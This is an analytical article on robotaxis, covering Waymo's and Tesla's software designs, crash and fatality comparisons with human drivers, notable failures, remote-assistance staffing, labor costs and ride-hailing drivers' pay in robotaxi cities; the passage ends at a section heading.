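For older self-driving software, engineers wrote rules for grouping lidar points into objects, assumed that other cars would more or less keep to their lanes and speeds, and tuned the planner's penalties one at a time. Neural networks took over object recognition first, then prediction, and then much of the planning. In December 2025 Waymo described a single large model, trained on its driving data, that it uses to train smaller models that run in the car. These predict what other road users will do and generate candidate paths for the Waymo. Waymo has kept the detailed maps and the explicit list of objects, and separate software checks each path before the car follows it. This design makes mistakes easier to trace, because engineers can tell whether the software missed a pedestrian or detected one and predicted the wrong movement.

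Tesla relies on cameras, without lidar or a detailed stored map, and uses a neural network for most of the steps from images to steering and speed. Cameras are cheap, and Tesla can collect examples from millions of customers' cars. But a camera doesn't measure distance, so the network has to estimate it. In the left turn above, a 10 percent error in the distance to the oncoming car would shift its estimated arrival by about half a second, and the margin was less than a second. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. As of October it wasn't close to Waymo's scale, according to Stumpf. Its safety is hard to judge from outside. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) notes that Tesla removes almost everything important from its federal crash reports,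 including the description of what happened. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, but outsiders don't know how many driverless miles its cars covered, so they can't calculate a crash rate.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human one

The most independent study of Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Teoh and colleagues used the crash reports that companies running level 4 vehicles must send to federal regulators. These include scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so comparing them directly with police records would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are. The researchers read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They answered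 no for 78 percent of the 736 usable reports and, to be cautious, counted every "maybe" as a yes.

That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos didn't yet run. The table gives rate ratios, which are Waymo's crashes per mile divided by human drivers' crashes per mile, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

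| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| From the side or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Waymo runs into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car runs into the back of a Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
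| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The human data are so plentiful that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the number of Waymo crashes, $N$. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{N}}$ gives the approximate ends of its 95% confidence interval. That factor is about 1.3 for 64 crashes but 3.1 for the three crashes involving cyclists, so the cyclist figure is compatible with Waymo being either much safer around bicycles than people are or much more dangerous.

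Waymo's own analysis covers over five times as many miles: 271.3 million driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in the five areas where it has enough data for a comparison. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes that set off an airbag were also down 82 percent, and those that caused a serious injury or death were down 95 percent. Applying the formula above to Waymo's counts gives intervals of roughly 79 to 85 percent for injuries and 77 to 85 percent for airbags. There were only about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, so that reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent.

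The larger sample also clears up the question about bicycles. Waymos had nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. Intersections are among the places where the cars do best, which suggests that judging gaps in traffic doesn't require an ability that only people have.

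Rear-end crashes have fallen the least, with 88 against an expected 169. Most of these seem to be other drivers' mistakes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, and in half of those the Waymo was stationary at a stop sign or a light. But in a couple of cases, the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there.

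### How fair the comparison is

Waymo has an interest in these results. It chose the method and employs most of the people who developed it. But it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals, outsiders can download the data, and federal rules require it to report the crashes. The IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They still had to use Waymo's mileage figures and rely mostly on its descriptions of the crashes, so neither study is completely independent of the company.

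Some of Waymo's choices make its safety record look better. Because people don't report every injury crash to the police, Waymo raises the human benchmark on the assumption that 32 percent are missing. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it. The federal file for June 2025 to July 2026 has four Waymo entries marked "serious" with hospitalization. Even if all four belong in Waymo's count and none is among the three already there, the total would be seven, 88 percent below the expected 58.

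Another complaint is that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low." The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars without automatic braking. Waymo replies that this is the driving its cars would replace. It also cites a study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that compared 25 million Waymo miles with people driving recent car models and found 90 percent fewer injury claims for Waymo.

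That reply works for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because many passengers might otherwise drive themselves. It is less helpful for judging whether software drives better than a taxi driver. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers' crash rates across a wide range of outcomes. If these drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs. To match Waymo, they would need to have about 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than average. Some individual drivers surely do, but it would be surprising if the whole occupation did.

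Waymo may also drive on easier roads. Both studies leave freeways out of the human figures, which is fair because freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would make human drivers look safer. But the IIHS study makes its comparison across whole urban areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8 percent of human crashes, which suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets. Waymo's own analysis partly corrects for this by weighting the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo look worse, because crash rates are higher late at night and a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human ones happened in the dark. Neither study covers driving in snow.

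In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that the gap between the cities may reflect differences in which crashes get reported to the police.

Finally, about half the Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes were unoccupied, and Teoh and colleagues say this is one reason for the low injury rate, since an empty car has no occupants to injure. It can't be the main reason. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they went off fell by as much as injuries did. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who are no safer when the car that hits them is empty, fell even further.

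There is strong evidence that Waymos crash less than the average driver on city streets. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepted this in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but said it had been shown "on a limited scale."

### Counting deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. The rule that a fleet with no deaths needs about $3/r$ miles comes from the chance of driving $M$ miles without a death, which is $e^{-rM}$ if the true rate is $r$. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

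$$e^{-rM} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

This comes to 275 million miles at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate used in a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Cummings cited the 275 million miles to the Senate in 2016 as a reason for much more testing. Waymo was about four million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put its pace at about 50 million miles a quarter.

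The calculation assumes that nobody has died, but Waymos have been involved in three fatal crashes. The injury lawyer Reyes (2026) lists them in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* and says that none of the records shows that a Waymo caused a death.

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car plowed into vehicles waiting at a red light and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, and Highways News' *San Francisco* described it as entirely blameless. NBC Bay Area called this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver.
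- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Another car then struck the rider.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a driver hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him into the opposite lane, where he hit a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

A fair comparison of Waymo and human drivers counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, regardless of fault. The Waymos in these crashes don't appear to have been at fault, but human drivers in fatal crashes are often blameless too, and the human statistics include them. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 vehicle involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion human-driven miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than 1.09 partly because one death in a two-car crash counts as two involvements.

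Each death raises the number of miles needed:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, just short of the 286 million it needed on the fairer comparison to show a lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. The Dallas crash came later, in a city outside Waymo's published mileage, so including it properly would mean adding the Dallas miles too. Another death may follow from a crash in Phoenix on November 16, when an oncoming car hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving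 two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reported that the other driver had life-threatening injuries. Waymo probably has a lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers, given its much lower rate of serious injuries, but the deaths alone don't yet prove it.

### When the situation is unusual

Averages can hide mistakes that a competent driver would hardly ever make. The best-known example involved a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was Waymo's main American rival. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had wrongly registered a side impact. Getting out of traffic makes sense after a minor side impact, but a person who had just seen someone go under the car would have stayed where they were and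 got out to look.

California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road and changed the software. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024, before Cruise had resumed carrying passengers without a driver, so the change was never properly tested.

Staying still can also be the wrong choice. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo traveling at 35 miles per hour and got out as it braked. The car rolled onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until an emergency crew lifted it off, according to Understanding AI. A taxi driver would have heard him shouting and moved the car. Staying still would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but here the car needed to move, and a driver decides which to do by understanding where the person is.

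Stopped school buses should be easier, because the law explicitly requires drivers to wait when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Any competent driver knows this rule, though many break it. The Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymos passing stopped buses during the fall of 2025. Waymo updated the software in November and issued a formal recall in December, but more violations followed. In one, in January 2026, the software sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had its signals on, and a person incorrectly answered no, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report.

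In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's software was designed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and the company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first. With so many signals out, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars sat in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers might hesitate at a dark signal too, but they don't all depend on the same remote staff. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively, though it will take another large blackout to show how well that works.

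Some failures of judgment are less obvious. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the company's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. Waymo says that a human wouldn't have slowed as quickly, which may be true. But it was drop-off time, and the spot was 40 feet from a school zone with a limit of 15. For a given braking force and distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. Braking from 17 to 6 reduces it by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, which is more than the $15^2 = 225$ needed to stop a car traveling at 15. At that speed, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked just as hard from the same spot. A careful driver who saw parents dropping off children might well have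 been going that slowly, even where the limit was 25.

Stopping is much more dangerous on freeways. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. About two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In March 2026, according to a passenger, another Waymo reached the edge of its operating domain near roadworks in Miami and stopped diagonally across an on-ramp for 45 minutes. A competent driver in either situation would have continued to the next exit.

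Later that spring Waymo took its cars off freeways altogether for more than two months, until the end of July. The decision may have been unrelated to the earlier incidents. The cars have since returned gradually, but it's too early to say how safe they are on freeways. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers still covers only surface streets.

Crash rates don't include many of these failures. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building in 2026, an empty Waymo blocked the road as emergency crews arrived. Body-camera video described in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) shows a deputy constable getting in and driving it out of the way.

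## The people a robotaxi service still needs

The deputy constable who moved the Waymo in Dallas did a job that a taxi driver would have done without thinking about it. Drivers do many small jobs like this, and a company that removes the driver has to give them to someone else, automate them or leave them undone.

### Where the driver's tasks go

Three engineers at George Washington University, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, traced these jobs in detail in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023). They took 11 robotaxi rides in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 13 experts who together knew the operations of six companies. They compared their findings with two long field studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and worked out who does each task. The table adapts their results.

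| Task | Ride-hailing | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Software |
| Cleaning, refueling or charging | Driver | Depot technician |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also looks after sensors and computers |
| Matching cars with riders | App | App, sometimes with a human dispatcher |
| Collecting the fare | App | App |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote staff and app |
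| Dealing with crashes and breakdowns | Driver | Field agent, who travels to the car |
| Helping riders inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Answering the software's requests | Not needed | Remote staff |

Some of this work didn't exist before. Depot technicians start up the software and download the data the cars collect. A former dispatcher told the researchers that the job was to keep enough cars on the road, spread out so that customers waited no more than 10 to 15 minutes. Kaplan and colleagues expected dispatchers to become less necessary as services stabilized. One interviewee expected cars to drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash.

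No one has taken over the driver's job of helping riders inside the car. Some robotaxis have automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but an interviewee said that little technology replaces "the people helping people part of it." A company could put an attendant on board, but it would again have to pay someone for the whole trip. *AI Behind the Wheel*, Leah Kaplan's dissertation, includes a 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, DC. On average, they would pay extra for an automated ride only if it came with an attendant. Few of them could have tried a robotaxi by then, and Waymo has since attracted plenty of customers to cars without attendants. Some women prefer riding alone because a driver has assaulted them.

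In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) added government occupation data to the observations, interviews and documents, and studied all the jobs in a taxi service together. They found that automating the driving changed how companies bundle tasks into jobs throughout the service, in three patterns they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's old job is a clear case of distribution, since its tasks now belong to technicians, field agents and remote staff. A remote worker who helps both riders and cars looks like consolidation, and work that exists only to support the software would presumably count as scaffolding. A study of driving hours alone would miss most of this. It would treat the taxi driver's job as gone and the mechanic's as unchanged, even though somebody still has to clean the car and the mechanic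 now has to know about lidar.

### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compared its own to the advice dispatchers give truckers today (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). In Waymo's reply, Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's assistants don't watch a car until its software sends a request.

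Suppose a delivery van is blocking a narrow street. Going by McNamara's description, the request would run like this:

1. The software detects the van, can't tell whether it is about to move, and sends a request. It may do so even when it could proceed confidently by itself.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who has the certificate for that type of problem. Data typically take 150 milliseconds to reach an assistant in the United States and 250 to reach one abroad.
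3. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. If the van pulls away, the car drives on, and the request no longer matters. Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers.
4. If the van stays put, the assistant looks at the scene and suggests a path around it.
5. The software checks that path against what the sensors now detect, and follows it, delays or rejects it.
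6. The assistant goes back into the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

An answer takes seconds on average. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

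In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates, so a delay that would hardly matter to someone answering a question about a parked van is dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 meters a second. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach the driver and the command takes as long to return, the car travels nearly 7 meters before it responds, not counting the driver's reaction time.

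Some companies allow a little remote driving. Tesla's staff can remotely drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla says they can start only when the car is stationary. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

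The companies told Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice. His office doubted this because a Waymo in the Austin school-bus case acted on a wrong answer from remote assistance. I think the doubt is justified for questions like that one. The software can check whether a suggested path is clear of cyclists, but it sent the query about the bus because it could not tell for certain whether the signals were on, so it had little to check the answer against.

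### California's count of assistance stops

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. McNamara wrote that the figures would reveal too much to competitors. But Waymo has to report some of this to California, and Hubbard gives a total of 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one stop every 25 rides, or every 200 miles. Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the state, so the average car had less than one such stop a day.

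It is less clear what counts as a stop. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) made companies report "stoppage events", in which a car is stopped when it should be moving. The figure of 161,824 probably counts the stoppages in which remote staff helped. If so, it leaves out requests that the software resolved before staff answered and answers that arrived while the car was moving. It may also include help that made no difference. A filing by Waymo (2026) raised the question of whether a car needed the help it received during a stop. The total is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for how often the software needs a person.

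The figures rule out people in an office secretly driving the cars, unless the data leaves out stops. A car that stops for help once in 200 miles handles the rest of an ordinary day's driving by itself.

McNamara wrote in February that better software had reduced requests per mile and that he expected this to continue. In California, the rate of assistance stops was unchanged between the second and third quarters, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, but that is a short period, and stops are not the same as requests. Stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4, but only because the cars drove more miles for each ride, so the rate per mile is the better guide to the software. Most of the extra miles were driven without passengers, though the rides also got longer.

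Neither rate shows how serious the stops were. A car stuck for ten seconds on an empty side street may count the same as one that blocks a fire engine. We also can't compare the rates with those of human drivers, who sometimes stop in confusion but don't report it. The most dangerous mistakes may not appear in either rate, because software that doesn't detect its own mistake won't stop or send a request in response to it.

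Waymo could also reduce the number of stops by making its cars less hesitant. Waymo's lawyer Allison Drutchas said after the San Francisco power cut that the company had learned a car should sometimes "trust its opinion and proceed" without waiting for an answer (Axios, *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, 2026). That may well be the right policy at a dark traffic signal, but it would reduce stops even if the software were no better at understanding the junction.

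### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time to support 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Half the assistants are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in two cities in the Philippines. The fleet has grown by about a third since then, so the ratio may have changed.

Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. Waymo's cars were covering four million miles a week. If a full-time driver averages 15 miles per hour over a 40-hour week, that distance would take about 6,700 drivers, or roughly 22 for every remote assistant employed.

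Even so, the assistants seem to spend most of their shifts waiting or handling requests that don't involve stopped cars, unless the stops take a very long time to resolve. At California's rate, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 assistance stops, or one every 36 minutes for each person on duty.

Waymo needs some spare staff because many cars can send requests at once. If 1,000 cars sent a request in the same minute and each took a minute to answer, 70 people would need about 14 minutes to answer them all. Something similar happened in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's Jack Stoddard told regulators that stalled cars got in the way of first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

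Older staffing estimates relied on data from test cars. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) used Cruise's 2018 test reports to model a taxi fleet and found that it would need far fewer remote operators than cars, which has held up. Goodall made the bolder estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, a figure that *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) repeats. He assumed that a car would need help once every 397 hours, as often as Waymo's test cars disengaged their software in California in 2018, and that the help would take five minutes each time.

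At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's cars in California now have an assistance stop about every 14 hours. With that rate, Goodall's estimate of the number of operators rises from 19,072 to roughly 550,000, or to 55,000 if each stop takes an operator only half a minute. Disengagements and assistance stops are different, so neither new figure is a forecast, but the original estimate looks much too low.

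### Labor cost per paid mile

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the costs of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service, using models built from 27 interviews, observed rides and company documents. Many earlier models had set the cost of robotaxi labor to zero. Kaplan et al. included frontline workers and found that labor was a significant cost, but robotaxis were still cheaper to operate than taxis. The results depended most on how many miles each car drove in a year and how much of the time it was in use.

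They also estimated that if work moved from taxis to robotaxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57 to 76 percent, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The estimate does not cover how many jobs will move.

A new Waymo depot in Nashville, run by Lyft, offers a rough check on the model's prediction. It has about 70 full-time staff, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Waymo's cars averaged about 1,330 miles a week each in February, the work of 2.2 full-time drivers. Suppose the depot serves 200 cars, which would otherwise take about 440 drivers. Adding 20 remote assistants to the depot staff gives 90 jobs, a fall of 80 percent. With only 100 cars and 10 assistants, the fall is 64 percent. These estimates are close to the model's prediction, though the true loss would be somewhat smaller because they leave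 out field agents and anyone who repairs the cars elsewhere.

The number of cars per worker has a large effect on cost, but only up to a point. If a worker costs $w$ an hour and looks after $n$ cars, each averaging $m$ paid miles per hour of the day, the labor cost per paid mile is

$$c = \frac{w}{n\,m}$$

Waymo's cars averaged about 8 miles for every hour of the day, including time parked or charging. In California, riders were on board for 52 percent of miles in the third quarter, so $m$ is about 4.1. The table uses a made-up cost of $30 an hour, including taxes and benefits.

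| Cars per worker on duty | Labor cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.26 |
| 5 | $1.45 |
| 10 | $0.73 |
| 20 | $0.36 |
| 43 | $0.17 |
| 100 | $0.07 |

Going from one car per worker to five saves almost $6 a mile, while going from 43 to 100 saves 10 cents. This explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that costs were very sensitive to staffing when each worker had few cars, but that companies reached economies of scale quickly. Waymo would save little by assigning many more cars to each remote assistant.

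Depots cost more than remote assistance. Seventy full-time workers come to about 17 on duty at any time, or one for every 12 cars if the Nashville depot serves 200. At $30 an hour each, they cost 60 cents per paid mile. Remote assistance adds 17 cents, for a total of 77. A human driver who costs $20 an hour, averages 15 miles per hour and drives 39 percent of those miles empty costs about $2.19 per paid mile. On these assumptions, automation saves nearly two-thirds of the labor cost, though the robotaxi company also has to buy and maintain the car. If the share of paid miles rose to what Waymo had in California in the second quarter, the 77 cents would fall to about 68.

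The 2024 model was based on much smaller services than today's. All the driverless passenger services in California together drove a little over two million miles in the three months to May 2024, while Waymo alone drove 33.3 million in the third quarter of 2026. Larger fleets can usually spread their staff over more cars, so job losses are now more likely to be near the top of the 57-to-76-percent range than the bottom. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested in 2023 that remote assistance would be hard to outsource, for technical and regulatory reasons, but Waymo now uses contractors in the Philippines for about half of it.

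### From the driver's seat to the depot

Some former ride-hailing drivers have moved into these jobs. Chauncy Thompson, who used to drive for Lyft, works at an existing Nashville depot, where he inspects, cleans and charges Waymos and checks their tires. He prefers it to driving, partly because the hours are regular. Jonathan Baines drove for Lyft for more than ten years and misses talking to passengers, but says of his new job, "I love this more." Lyft arranged both interviews, as Landymore points out, so the two workers' views may not be typical. The title of Reist's (2026) interview with an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, *Cleaning Up Poop*, suggests a less pleasant side of the work.

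Pay is the hardest part to compare. A full-time depot job would have to pay a little over $20 an hour to match the median annual pay of $42,100 for taxi drivers on a company payroll. Even at a somewhat lower wage, it might be better than ride-hailing, since a depot worker doesn't have to supply a car or pay for its fuel and repairs.

Regular hours suit full-time drivers, but not people who fit driving around another job or childcare. Ride-hailing drivers can log off when they like, while Waymo's remote assistants typically work nine-hour shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. or 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Aurora's work 12-hour shifts, by day or by night, three or four days in a row.

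Remote jobs also have more requirements. Waymo requires a driver's license, five years with a clean driving record, a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of color vision and spatial recognition. Assistants in the Philippines also need upper-intermediate English. Every assistant has to recertify every six months, and those who make a mistake are immediately taken off live work until they have retrained. Driving experience still has some value. Tesla looks for remote staff who have worked in ride-hailing or a similar job, Aurora has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers as assistants, and many field agents used to be safety drivers. Waymo still employs professional drivers to test its software.

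Depot workers have to be near the cars, so their jobs stay in the cities where drivers lose work. Remote assistants can work anywhere with a good connection, and jobs based in the Philippines don't help drivers in Nashville. Lyft and Waymo plan to fill half the jobs at the new Nashville depot, or about 35, with former ride-hailing drivers. If the depot serves 200 cars, those jobs would employ roughly one in 13 of the full-time drivers whose work the cars could do.

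## Ride-hailing drivers' work and pay in five US robotaxi cities

Most drivers who lose fares to robotaxis won't take jobs at robotaxi depots. Layoff figures don't count them, so the evidence has to come from their trip counts and earnings. Uber and Lyft have this data but publish little about individual cities. The best public source is Gridwise, whose app tracks earnings for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. In 2025 and 2026 it released three sets of figures on cities where robotaxis operate. In the first two, hourly pay had fallen in most of those cities, but in the third, San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings were up 16 percent.

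### How Gridwise measures pay

Gridwise gets its data from drivers who use its app, including their routes with and without passengers and a breakdown of their earnings. The second release, Gridwise (2026), drew on records of more than 800 million trips and $8.5 billion in earnings. The sample is large but not random. People who download an app to increase their earnings probably drive more hours than those who do a few trips at weekends, and they may be better at finding fares.

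The releases also use several measures of pay, which are related like this:

$$\text{pay per quarter} = \text{pay per trip} \times \text{trips per hour} \times \text{hours per quarter}$$

Hourly pay is roughly pay per trip multiplied by trips per hour. A driver can therefore earn more per trip but less per hour by making fewer trips, or earn less per hour but more per quarter by working more hours. In the second quarter of 2026, drivers nationally averaged $15.78 per trip and $24.41 per working hour, or about 1.5 trips an hour, according to Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy*. Both pay figures are before drivers' own costs.

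### Hourly pay in 2025

The first release compared July 2025 with July 2024 in four cities, leaving out Atlanta, where Waymo had only just opened. The second compared the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024 and included Atlanta. The table shows the changes in hourly pay alongside Waymo's share of rides. The pay figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and its later article *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*. The shares come from a Lyft-funded report on robotaxis that Truslow and Higgins wrote for the Eno Center for Transportation.

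| City | Waymo's share of rides in its service area, June 2025 | Hourly pay, year to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 20.5% | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Phoenix | 6% | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| Austin | 4% | −5.3% | no fall |
| Los Angeles | 2.4% | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Atlanta | just opened | not included | no fall |
| United States | – | +1.0% | +1.8% |

San Francisco had by far the largest share of robotaxi rides and the largest fall in pay in the first release, but pay in the other three cities did not fall in proportion to their share of robotaxi rides. The decline in Los Angeles is the hardest to attribute to robotaxis. If every Waymo ride there had replaced a ride with a human driver, drivers in the service area would have lost about 2.4 percent of their trips. But the share of their time that Los Angeles drivers spent with a passenger fell by 8.6 percent,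 compared with 3.1 percent in San Francisco and 2.9 percent nationally, so something else must account for most of the Los Angeles decline.

Drivers in Austin spent slightly more of their time with passengers than a year earlier and completed more trips per hour. They still earned 5.3 percent less per hour, so the average trip must have paid less. Robotaxis don't seem to have left drivers idle, though they may have given Uber a reason to offer them less. Uber and Lyft were also cutting incentive payments nationwide, by 47 percent per trip.

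By late 2025 the biggest gap was in trips per hour, which fell 5.3 percent in the five cities and 2.6 percent nationally. Quartz reported that the share of time with a passenger fell by similar amounts, 2.5 percent in the robotaxi cities and 2.1 percent nationally, so longer waits between fares would explain little of the gap. If both figures for the five cities are right, the average trip there took about 3 percent longer. Robotaxis could have been taking the short city rides and leaving human drivers with the longer ones, though worse traffic would have the same effect.

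Longer trips would also help explain why pay per trip rose in most of the five cities. In Los Angeles, trips per hour fell by nearly 10 percent but hourly pay fell by only 3.7 percent, which implies pay per trip rose by about 7 percent. The same calculation gives a national increase of about 4.5 percent.

In San Francisco and Phoenix, the fall in hourly pay was smaller in the second release than in the first, even though Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025. If robotaxis were the main cause, we would expect a larger fall in the second release, unless Uber and Lyft were doing something to offset it.

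### Lower fees and higher bonuses in 2026

The third release suggests that they were. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the platform fee, the part of a rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps, in the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter two years earlier. The median fee fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip in the five robotaxi cities, while it rose from $2.97 to $3.54 nationwide. As a share of the fare, the fee fell by 46 percent in San Francisco, 29 percent in Atlanta, 18 percent in Austin, 13 percent in Phoenix and 3 percent in Los Angeles.

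Bonuses in the five cities rose from 50 cents a trip to $1.43, while other incentives fell from 41 cents to 18 cents. Together, these changes added 70 cents a trip to drivers' pay.

San Francisco changed the most. The median rider paid $16.95 in both years, but the platform's median fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers received the whole difference, their pay per trip rose by about 10 percent. To reach the 16 percent rise in quarterly pay, another 5 percent or so would have to come from extra trips, longer hours or a change in who was driving. These calculations are approximate because they use medians.

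Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reported Gridwise's finding that drivers in Los Angeles, by contrast, have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Both cities are under the same state laws, so a change in California's rules can't explain why fees collapsed in one and barely changed in the other.

### Why the releases seem to conflict

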